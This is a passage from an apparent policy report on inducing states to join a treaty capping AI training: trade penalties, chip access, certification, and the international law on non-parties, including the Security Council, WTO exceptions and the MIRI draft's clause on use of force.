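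The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. When it took effect in April 1997, it banned parties from trading with non-parties in Schedule 1 chemicals, which are mostly weapons with few other uses. Three years later the ban extended to Schedule 2, which includes ingredients for inks and flame retardants. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, an exporter needs a certificate from the non-party's government stating what the buyer will use them for.

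If the United States had stayed out, these rules would have treated American companies as outsiders. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, estimated that this would have put up to $600 million a year in sales at risk. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but it was enough for the association to lobby for a treaty that would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

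The United States ratified just four days before the treaty took effect. The trade rules alone cannot explain that timing, because the Schedule 2 ban was still three years away. The more immediate loss from staying out would have been influence over the new inspectorate, including the chance for Americans to work in it. But the trade rules had led businesses to lobby for the treaty well before the ban was due to start.

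The same rules have had little effect on governments with military reasons for staying out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have never become parties. Syria joined in 2013, after thirteen years of the Schedule 2 ban, when the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) calculated how large a penalty would keep countries in a demanding climate agreement. In his model, club members charge at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each would choose whatever made it richest. He tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10%.

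In one example of how the penalty works, all other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4%. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| US choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of the tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there were no tariff, but the tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by taxing imports from the countries still outside. Many other sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but members profit from this one, which makes the threat believable.

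No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, and at lower tariffs most countries preferred to pay the penalty. Nordhaus explains that cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

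He assumed that governments would first change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. In *Boon or Bane?*, Hagen and Schneider (2017) found that when outsiders can impose their own tariffs, the result depends on whether the coalition exceeds a certain size. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) also allowed retaliation, and let the founding members choose the most effective tariffs. They found that if the EU and the United States founded the club, every country would join at a carbon price of up to $53. With China as a third founder, the limit would rise to $89.

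### Which assumptions carry over to AI

The finding about ambition probably applies to AI agreements too, which is discouraging for a cap on AI training. A strict cap resembles the $100 carbon price because it would require the leading states to give up a great deal while the penalty for staying out remained the same. In the American example, tariffs would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out, about 0.1% of its economic output in 2011. A government that expected AI to bring decisive economic or military advantages would readily accept that loss.

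The assumption of no retaliation does not fit the two leading AI states. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. The two governments reduced their tariffs in May without either conceding on the main issues. The April tariffs were more than ten times the highest Nordhaus tested.

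A climate club can also work if a country stays out. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon price of $100 and a 50% tariff on non-members. The club can leave Russia out because every ton of emissions that its members avoid still helps. But if one state outside an AI agreement could build an uncontrolled superintelligence that endangered everyone, restraint by all the other states would not make up for that state's absence. Nordhaus says that a catastrophic threshold would raise different design problems, but his model does not include one.

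The clearest lesson for an AI treaty comes from Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, whose club reaches every country because its founders already control much of world trade. The club can demand more if China is also a founder. An AI coalition that began without the United States and China would have much less to withhold from countries that stayed out. If both were founders, they could put strong pressure on other countries to join, but they would need other reasons to join themselves.

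### Certifying jurisdictions

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a similar club in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each state's rules and enforcement met agreed standards, and would certify the state instead of individual companies or models. Certified states would refuse imports from uncertified ones if AI was used anywhere in the supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

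Civil aviation works in a similar way. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that India's aviation regulator did not meet international safety standards and stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The penalty worked because India also benefited from safer flights, the problems were inexpensive to fix, and Indian airlines wanted the routes.

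The import ban would be harder to apply to AI because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model. The Montreal Protocol's plan for goods made with CFCs failed for the same reason. Certified states could block all goods from an uncertified country, just as Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all goods from a non-member, but that would cost their own consumers far more. A ban on AI services, such as access to a model over the internet, would be easier to check and would target the companies the treaty aims to regulate.

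Powerful countries also tend to escape penalties under certification schemes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with caution. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but had not blacklisted it by late 2025, despite several requests from Ukraine. An AI organisation would probably find it at least as hard to refuse certification to the United States or China.

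### Chips only for members

Other proposals would reserve the most important input, advanced chips, for members. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such plan, which Belfield calls a "Secure Chips Agreement", or a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

The MIRI draft has more detailed rules. Only parties may own or operate the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other, with tracking, but not to non-parties. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, and even sales between parties need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a country for much longer. They see the right to make and own chips without interference from other states as a reason to join.

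The draft does not stop a non-party from renting computing power in a member's monitored data centre, though its drafters suggest that members could ban this too. Renting lets members see what the non-party is doing and cut off its access quickly, but also gives it less reason to join. A ban would give the non-party more reason to join, but also more reason to buy smuggled chips.

The United Arab Emirates has already changed its behaviour to get American technology. G42, the country's leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules. An AI treaty could make similar access conditional on inspections.

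For now, however, a country can get American chips without accepting any limit on AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software. As long as that policy continues, access to chips rewards countries for siding with the United States in its competition with China, not for joining a treaty. Denying chips would also cost Nvidia and other sellers money, while members of Nordhaus's club gain from their tariffs, so governments might find a chip ban harder to keep up than a tariff.

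### Sharing benefits and computing power

Scher and colleagues propose offering members access to AI infrastructure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by promising its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could give hospitals and universities in poorer member states time on supervised chips and help running existing models.

Dividing the benefits could cause disputes that threaten the agreement. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain a total of 300 by cooperating and agree to take 100 each. If a majority can decide, two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. He left payments between countries out of his model for this reason.

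The Multilateral Fund limited the problem by paying the costs of compliance instead of dividing the total gains. For an AI treaty, these costs could include registering chips, hosting inspectors and moving small clusters into monitored data centres. Most states have few large clusters, so the bill should be affordable. Compensating a country for the AI industry it might have built would be much harder, because nobody could agree on what that industry would have been worth.

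Supervised computing time might be a better reward than chips. A member that receives chips still has them if it later breaks the rules, but the host of a data centre can end a user's access the same day. Recipients may dislike that dependence, and governments that want AI systems under their own control could prefer to buy fewer chips and keep them at home.

### How much leverage chips now provide

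Denying a country chips hurts it most if it wants to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take about 39,000 chips for a month. Those chips would cost around $1.2 billion at 2025 prices, and few countries outside the treaty could buy that many in secret.

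But a run at the limit would take only about 390 chips for a month and cost around $12 million. The same researchers estimate that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The ban could therefore keep an outsider away from the frontier but fail to stop it from exceeding the limit.

Chips have already been smuggled on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain, but even a much smaller share would amount to far more than a few hundred chips. A treaty requiring American and Chinese officials to track chips together could close some smuggling routes, but it would also raise the price that outsiders were willing to pay.

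Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further reduce what an outsider loses. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for about two months and released it in this form in December 2024. The model takes up about 671 gigabytes in the format DeepSeek used. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape the draft's monitoring could run it, though only for a limited number of users. A state that mainly wants to use AI would therefore lose less from a chip ban than one that wants to build its own.

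China has more alternatives than any other country the ban might target. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, but mostly less powerful ones. According to 2026 figures reported by 何, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Chinese manufacturers also lack ASML's most advanced chip-making machines, which the Netherlands has never let the company export to China.

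These shortages slow China down but don't make it dependent on American goodwill. Finke (2026) estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, despite the much larger gap in computing power. In August and September 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying one chip that Nvidia had adapted to American export limits and told them to stop buying another. A government that refuses weaker chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to accept a cap on AI in exchange for them.

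American policy has also changed too often for a threat to withhold chips to be convincing. In April 2025 a new licence requirement stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip adapted to earlier American limits, but in July the government agreed to let sales resume. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China its more powerful H200 chips if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to expect that the United States may later allow sales of chips it now withholds, whether or not China joins a treaty.

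### What could move the United States or China

A penalty works on a small state when the larger market or supplier imposing it can do without that state. The United States and China are the larger markets and suppliers, and either could badly hurt other countries by retaliating. The table compares how the main terms would affect these two countries and a small state without a frontier developer.

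| Term | Small state | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips for non-parties | Strong effect if it needs imports | Limited, because controls already apply and China makes its own | Little, unless Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cut off supplies |
| No sales of AI services to members | Strong if it exports them | Moderate, because of its large home market | Moderate for companies, but the government could retaliate |
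| Money for compliance | Useful | Negligible | None, because it would be a donor |
| Supervised access to advanced chips | Strong | Potentially strong | None |
| Verified restraint by the rival power | Small | Strong if it fears losing the race or a catastrophe | Strong if it fears a catastrophe |

China might respond better to an offer of chips than to a threat to withhold them. The United States already withholds its best chips, so the threat would add little pressure. Under the MIRI draft, China could buy American chips for monitored data centres as soon as the agreement took effect, and sales would normally be approved. This would relieve a shortage and let Chinese companies serve more users with existing models. The United States could still veto sales of chip-making machines. American officials would need to trust the monitoring, because the chips would also help China if the agreement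 collapsed.

The United States has little to gain from chips or money that other countries could offer. Its allies have some influence because American AI companies sell to customers around the world. If the EU, Japan, India and others admitted AI services only from certified countries, those companies might lobby for an agreement, as chemical exporters did in the 1990s. But in August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The United States could therefore use its control of chips to discourage other governments from restricting its AI services.

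Companies might accept a cap more readily if they could still earn well under it. DuPont expected to have substitutes for CFCs, which made limits on CFCs easier for the industry to accept. An AI treaty could leave companies free to sell existing models and build specialised systems for medicine or driving. That would suit a company that already sells strong products, but not one whose investors are counting on much more capable models.

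The strongest incentive either power can offer the other is its own verified restraint. This matters only to a government that would rather see both countries stop than try to win. The United States would probably have to see AI as more dangerous than it does now to prefer that. The discovery of the ozone hole helped governments move from a general framework in March 1985 to binding cuts in September 1987. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect, but trade penalties would not, because they provide no evidence of danger.

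Penalties and rewards are therefore more useful for expanding an AI agreement than for starting one. The original text could include the ban on chip sales but delay it until both the United States and China have joined. If the ban began while one of them was still outside, that country could sell chips to every state the members had cut off, which would make staying out more profitable for both the seller and its customers.

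## What the law allows against a state that has not joined

An agreement to cap AI training would impose no legal duties on a state that refused to join. The members could still pass laws for their own markets and territory that made staying out expensive. A state can also acquire duties through customary law or a decision of the UN Security Council. Some members might want to use force, which the MIRI draft would authorise but the UN Charter forbids in most circumstances.

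### No duties without consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Article X of the MIRI draft, for example, lets the Executive Council ask non-parties for information about suspected AI projects, but a non-party could ignore the request without breaking any rule.

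Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 presumes that a non-party agrees to them. A state that uses such a right must meet its conditions. An AI treaty could therefore offer every non-party supervised computing time on condition that it registers its large chip clusters. A government that disliked the cap could accept the offer without joining.

A non-party could also accept a duty in writing, such as a duty to admit inspectors. The duty would then be hard to escape, because Article 37 requires both the treaty's parties and the non-party to consent to ending or changing it, unless they agreed otherwise.

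Members can pressure a holdout to join, within limits. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. The article does not cover economic pressure. Several developing countries wanted it to, but the 1969 conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A state that joined an AI treaty to escape sanctions would therefore be bound. If it joined to avoid an unlawful air strike, it could later argue that its consent was void. That argument might fail, since other governments treated Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention as valid despite the American threat of air strikes.

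### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from binding outsiders as customary law. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists only if states follow a general practice and do so because they believe the law requires or permits it. The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any particular length of time.

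A cap on training would have difficulty meeting both requirements. The International Law Commission's commentaries cite a judgment in which the International Court of Justice looked for the practice of states whose interests are "specially affected". For a cap, those would include the United States and China, so a hundred governments without a leading developer could hardly create the rule. Most of those governments have never carried out a training run near the proposed limit, but this is weak evidence of custom, because abstaining counts only if a state believes it has a duty to abstain. Compliance by the treaty's members would also be weak evidence, since they might be observing the cap only because the treaty obliges them to.

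Even if a customary rule emerged, a state could exempt itself as a persistent objector. It would have to object clearly while the rule was still forming, tell other states and maintain its objection afterwards. The United States has already rejected global governance of AI in general terms, but to be safe it would need to object to the specific limit as soon as other states began to treat that limit as law. The United States, the United Kingdom and France did something similar in 2017, when they said they would not accept any claim that the nuclear prohibition treaty contributed to customary law.

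*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international duty to regulate AI, partly because of the right to life. Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" killing, and the article argues that no research or defence goal could justify losing control of a technology that then caused human extinction. If this is right, the duty applies even to states outside any AI treaty. But it would not specify which training runs to forbid, so a government that thought its developers' safety measures were adequate could claim to be meeting the duty already.

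### Laws made by the Security Council

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, including those that object. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions and other measures, or authorise force. Its decisions override members' other treaty obligations.

The Council normally uses these powers to respond to particular crises. On 28 April 2004, however, it laid down general rules in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The resolution requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such activities, and to control the related materials, including their export. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, count this as only the second resolution of its kind, after one on terrorism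 that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to control exports of advanced chips and to forbid companies from training models above the cap. This approach fits AI fairly well because Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors broadly enough to include ordinary companies. It fits government projects less well because the resolution's ban on weapons activities applies only to non-state actors. A resolution on AI would therefore have to explicitly forbid states' own training runs.

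The United States and the United Kingdom drafted Resolution 1540, then brought in the other three permanent members, and only later showed a text to the rest of the Council. More than 30 states outside the Council commented at an open meeting. India objected that 15 states were legislating for everyone. Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII might justify force against a state that did not comply. The British delegate replied that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan, then an elected member, voting in favour.

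India had to comply although it had no vote. It would also have to comply with a binding resolution on AI, and would have a vote only if it held one of the Council's ten elected seats. A binding resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom or France. The Council could impose a cap on India, Israel or the United Arab Emirates, but not on the United States or China against its will. Russia could also block the resolution even if the United States and China both wanted it.

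### Domestic law and foreign companies

A government can regulate foreign companies that do business in its territory, whether or not their home state has joined a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some foreign providers and users of AI systems when people in the EU use the output. If a provider breaks the rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

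After joining a cap, the EU could ban the sale of any model trained above the limit after a certain date. An American company would then have to choose between the larger model and its European customers, but the United States would have no obligation to the EU. The ban would not affect a developer that sold nothing in Europe, such as a military laboratory. The AI Act in its present form also excludes military systems and research on models not yet on the market.

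The home state can also fight back. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe, including the part of each flight outside European airspace. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the law because it applied only to aircraft that used European airports. But China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress authorised a similar ban. Under pressure from other governments, the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights within a year.

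Controlling technology can extend a country's reach further than controlling a market. In 2020 the United States changed its export rules so that Taiwan's TSMC could no longer make advanced chips for Huawei with American equipment. An AI coalition could restrict factories in countries that had never joined by attaching similar conditions to its machines and software.

### The International Criminal Court and citizens of non-parties

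The long dispute over the International Criminal Court concerns the difference between binding a state and affecting its citizens. The Rome Statute lets the Court prosecute nationals of non-parties for crimes committed on a party's territory. On this basis, the Court has investigated possible war crimes by American personnel in Afghanistan.

The US Department of Justice (2026) rejected this jurisdiction in a letter to the Court's president on 29 June, arguing that "a treaty cannot bind a non-consenting country" and that the Court therefore has no authority over Americans anywhere. JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) reports that the United States and Israel both insist that the Court cannot prosecute their nationals without a Security Council referral. In August 2026 Washington sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to DW.

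The Court's defenders agree that the treaty does not bind the United States, but argue that the Court can prosecute an American without binding the United States to it. Any country can try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *International Criminal Court Committee Statement Against US Efforts to Disable and Dismantle* points out that Americans have always been subject to trial abroad and that the United States has even extradited some of them. On this view, the treaty's parties gave the Court a power they already had. Just Security adds that negotiators discussed the issue at length and that the provision has been in the treaty from the start.

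This answer is convincing for ordinary defendants. The United States has no duty under the Rome Statute to arrest suspects, hand over evidence or help pay for the Court, which are the duties that only its consent could create. The American case is stronger for serving leaders, who have immunity from foreign national courts. Lawyers disagree about whether parties can give an international court a power over such leaders that their own courts lack. American governments have not applied the objection consistently. In 2023 President Biden called the Court's warrant for President Putin justified, although Russia is not a party.

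The same distinction would apply to an AI treaty. A member could prosecute an Indian engineer who helped carry out a prohibited training run on the member's territory, whether or not India had joined. It could also punish its own citizens for doing such work abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers who move to a non-party state to know that they still risk arrest. But a member would have much weaker grounds for prosecuting an Indian engineer who had worked only in India. The deliberate pursuit of superintelligence is not currently a crime against humanity, but Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating it as one, which would give states a stronger basis for trying foreigners.

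### Trade limits under world trade rules

A ban on selling chips to non-parties would conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. The GATT forbids most export and import bans and requires members to treat one another equally. An AI treaty could not remove these rights from a WTO member that had not joined it. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when one state belongs to two treaties and another belongs to only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations. North Korea and Iran could not bring a WTO complaint because they are not members. China is a member, and it filed a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022.

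The coalition would have to rely on an exception. Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may choose its own level of protection and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The ruling would help a coalition that feared superintelligence, because experts disagree about the danger.

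The rule against arbitrary discrimination would be harder to satisfy. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body rejected the way the United States applied the ban, because officials demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries. The United States then began accepting programmes of comparable effectiveness and made serious efforts to negotiate, and in 2001 it won. A chip ban that applied to every non-party, as the MIRI draft's does, would be vulnerable for the same reason. An exemption for non-parties that observed the cap and accepted inspections, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would make the ban much easier to defend.

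Article XXI of the GATT allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have rejected this view.

| Case | Security measure | Panel's ruling |
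|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Limits on goods crossing Russia | Panels can review whether an emergency exists; the conflict with Ukraine was one, so Russia won |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from protecting its rights in Saudi courts | The break in relations was an emergency, but it did not justify failing to prosecute piracy of the broadcasts |
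| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | World overcapacity in steel was not a grave enough emergency, so the United States lost |

A coalition would have to show that the danger from AI amounted to an emergency between states. A rival's secret attempt to build superintelligence might qualify, but general worry about future models probably would not. The exception also covers trade in some goods that supply armed forces, which could justify denying chips to a military project. It also covers measures to carry out a state's UN Charter obligations to keep the peace, so a Security Council resolution requiring the chip ban would largely settle whether the exception applies.

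Services such as access to a model over the internet fall under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions. In practice, a coalition that lost a case might face few consequences. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did over steel. Non-parties could still retaliate with trade restrictions.

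### The MIRI draft's clause on force

Article XII of the MIRI draft applies to parties and non-parties alike. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to start, any party may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Parties should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, though they can skip these steps in an emergency. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

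Scher and colleagues base the clause on self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves. They reason that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that it could arrive too fast for states to wait. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the danger of a non-signatory building a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit, but they prefer to state it because they think a clear threat deters better and allows the text to limit abuse.

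The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) describes them as Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. The usual standard for imminence comes from a nineteenth-century dispute over an American ship, the *Caroline*. Fair Observer summarises it as a need for self-defence that is instant and overwhelming, and leaves no choice of means or time to deliberate. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

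| Test | Usual requirement | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | An attack has begun or is imminent | Work on superintelligence is enough |
| Imminence | The attack is about to happen | The work has begun or is about to begin |
| Necessity | No peaceful means would stop the attack | Force is a last resort, but emergencies can shorten the earlier steps |
| Proportionality | No more force than defence requires | The same, with limits on aims and targets |

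Article XII is close to the ordinary law on necessity and proportionality but differs on imminence, because its test is whether the development work is imminent, not whether an attack is. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) explains that a state may strike first only when its opponent has decided to attack and has prepared its forces to do so immediately. A company that begins a large training run has usually neither decided to attack nor prepared forces for it.

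A looser reading would help the draft somewhat. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, in an analysis reported by Middle East Eye, notes that some lawyers would allow a strike at the last opportunity to stop an attack, even if the attack is further away. Supporters of Article XII could argue that a training run is that last opportunity, because nobody could defend against a superintelligence once it existed. But this reading still requires an opponent with the intent and the capability to attack. A government that builds a dangerous system by mistake does not intend to attack anyone, and its developers may believe the system is safe. The argument works better against a state that plans to use superintelligence to disarm its rivals.

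Scher and colleagues cite precedents in which states used force against weapons programmes, but these do not show that the law allowed it. One is the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which a group of UN human rights experts called "a blatant act of aggression", according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Scher and colleagues also point to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but its powers belong to the Council, not to individual states.

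In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) counts nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed the Supreme Leader and much of the military command. American officials justified the operation as anticipatory self-defence against a nuclear programme. The MIRI draft would forbid such broad aims, but the war shows how much force a government might use under that justification.

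The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that most cyber operations cause too little harm to count as a use of force, so a state would not usually need to claim self-defence to justify cyber sabotage. It would still have to respect other limits, such as the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A state may break some of its international obligations in response to another state's wrongdoing, but a non-party that exceeds the cap has not broken the treaty. The coalition might plead necessity, a narrow defence for acts that are the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, but this would not excuse an unlawful use of force.

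Even in a lawful war, not every data centre would be a lawful target. After Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026, Just Security examined when such buildings qualify as military objectives and what precautions an attacker must take. A cluster used for a prohibited training run might be in the same building as servers holding hospital and bank records. The draft requires parties to limit civilian harm "wherever practical", subject to the needs of the mission, but the law of armed conflict would also prohibit an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

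### Why the parties' consent is not enough

Under Article XII, the parties would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. This promise might have some effect between parties, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent years in advance, and whether that consent still counts if its government objects when the action takes place.

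A non-party has given no such consent. If the United States and China agreed that either could bomb a data centre in a third country, they would give up only their own right to complain. The UN Charter would still protect the third country against force. If the strike were serious enough to count as an armed attack, the country could defend itself, and its allies could help if it asked. The draft also refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" its articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it.

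Article XII, the clause on force, could endanger the rest of the agreement. Most lawyers regard the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow them to save the remaining provisions. A non-party, or a party that wants to leave, could therefore argue that Article XII invalidates the cap as well. The parties would answer that Article XII only recognises a right of self-defence that states already have. A court would probably try to interpret it that way, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by limiting force to what the Charter permits.

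The United States and China could also replace the authorisation with a promise to bring evidence of a dangerous project to the Security Council and not to veto sanctions or, as a last resort, force against it. If the other three permanent members also did not veto the resolution and it won nine votes, the Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a state that had never accepted the cap. The promise would be hardest to trust if the project belonged to the United States or China, because a veto that broke it would still block the resolution.

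## Terms for a state that joins late

A state that stays out of a treaty can change its mind years later, perhaps after an election or a serious accident. By then the founders have settled the rules and inspections have begun. The terms for joining late determine how much the state must give up, and other states outside the treaty will consider those terms when deciding whether to keep waiting.

### Accession once a treaty is in force

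A treaty's accession clause sets out who decides whether a new state can join. Some treaties are open to any state, while others require an invitation, a vote or an agreement on terms. Once a state has any approval it needs, its head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument of accession. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, this document must identify the treaty and contain an unambiguous commitment to carry it out. The official who delivers it does not need full powers.

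Disarmament treaties often open for accession only after they enter into force, because states can still sign them until then. If a state submits an instrument of accession too early, the UN Secretary-General holds it until the treaty allows accession. While held, the instrument does not count towards entry into force, according to a UN handbook on final clauses.

Obligations usually start on the day of deposit, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention they start thirty days later. Libya deposited its accession on 6 January 2004, and the treaty bound it from 5 February, according to *State of Libya* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. Libya then had another thirty days to declare its weapons.

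Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally apply to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it bound the state. A training run that finished before a cap bound the state would therefore not be a breach. But the model would still exist, so the treaty could regulate its use from the day the state became bound.

A state that joins after the parties have amended the treaty becomes a party to the amended version unless it expresses a different intention (Article 40). The founders can include a treaty clause that prevents newcomers from choosing a looser original version.

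### Open, invited and negotiated accession

The Chemical Weapons Convention is open to every state on the same terms, but Libya's accession showed that those terms may not suit a state that joins late. The treaty let states convert former weapons plants to civilian use only until April 2003. Libya joined nine months later and wanted to make medicines for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis at its plant in Rabta. In October 2004 the OPCW's Executive Council unanimously recommended changing the rule. An American diplomatic cable reposted by Scoop describes Russia as the most notable holdout, which agreed only late in the session. The new rule, reproduced in OPCW (2005), requires the council to set a new deadline for any state that joins after the original one, so later newcomers did not have to bargain for the same treatment.

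Like the Framework Convention, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime admits outside states by invitation. Every state joins on the same terms, but any party can veto a candidate. In November 2026 the Budapest Convention had 84 parties, including more than 30 from outside the Council of Europe that had joined by invitation. Brazil was invited in December 2019, deposited its instrument of accession in November 2022 and became bound in March 2023. India has declined to join because it took no part in the drafting. An invitation cannot resolve that objection, because a state that joins late still has to accept a text that others wrote.

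At the World Trade Organization (WTO), each newcomer negotiates its own terms, which two-thirds of the members must approve. In practice the members decide by consensus, so any member can hold out for concessions. China applied to join the WTO's predecessor in July 1986 and entered the WTO in December 2001, after negotiating separately with dozens of members. It accepted obligations that most founders did not have. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges of Chinese imports more easily than imports from one another. China also promised to abolish nearly all its export duties, and in 2014 WTO judges ruled that it could not use the treaty's environmental exception to defend such duties on rare earths.

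China's fifteen-year negotiation to join the World Trade Organization gave members time to secure major reforms first. Members of a treaty capping AI training could not wait that long for a state with large data centres. The 1992 International Sugar Agreement offers a faster model. The treaty's council sets the conditions for each newcomer, including how many votes it gets, and the newcomer must state in its instrument of accession that it accepts all of them.

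| Route | Who decides | Terms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The newcomer alone | The same for all | Rules written for founders may not fit |
| Invitation (Budapest Convention) | The Committee of Ministers and every party | The same for all | Any party can block a rival |
| Negotiation with members (WTO) | Two-thirds of members, in practice all | Different for each newcomer | Many years of bargaining |
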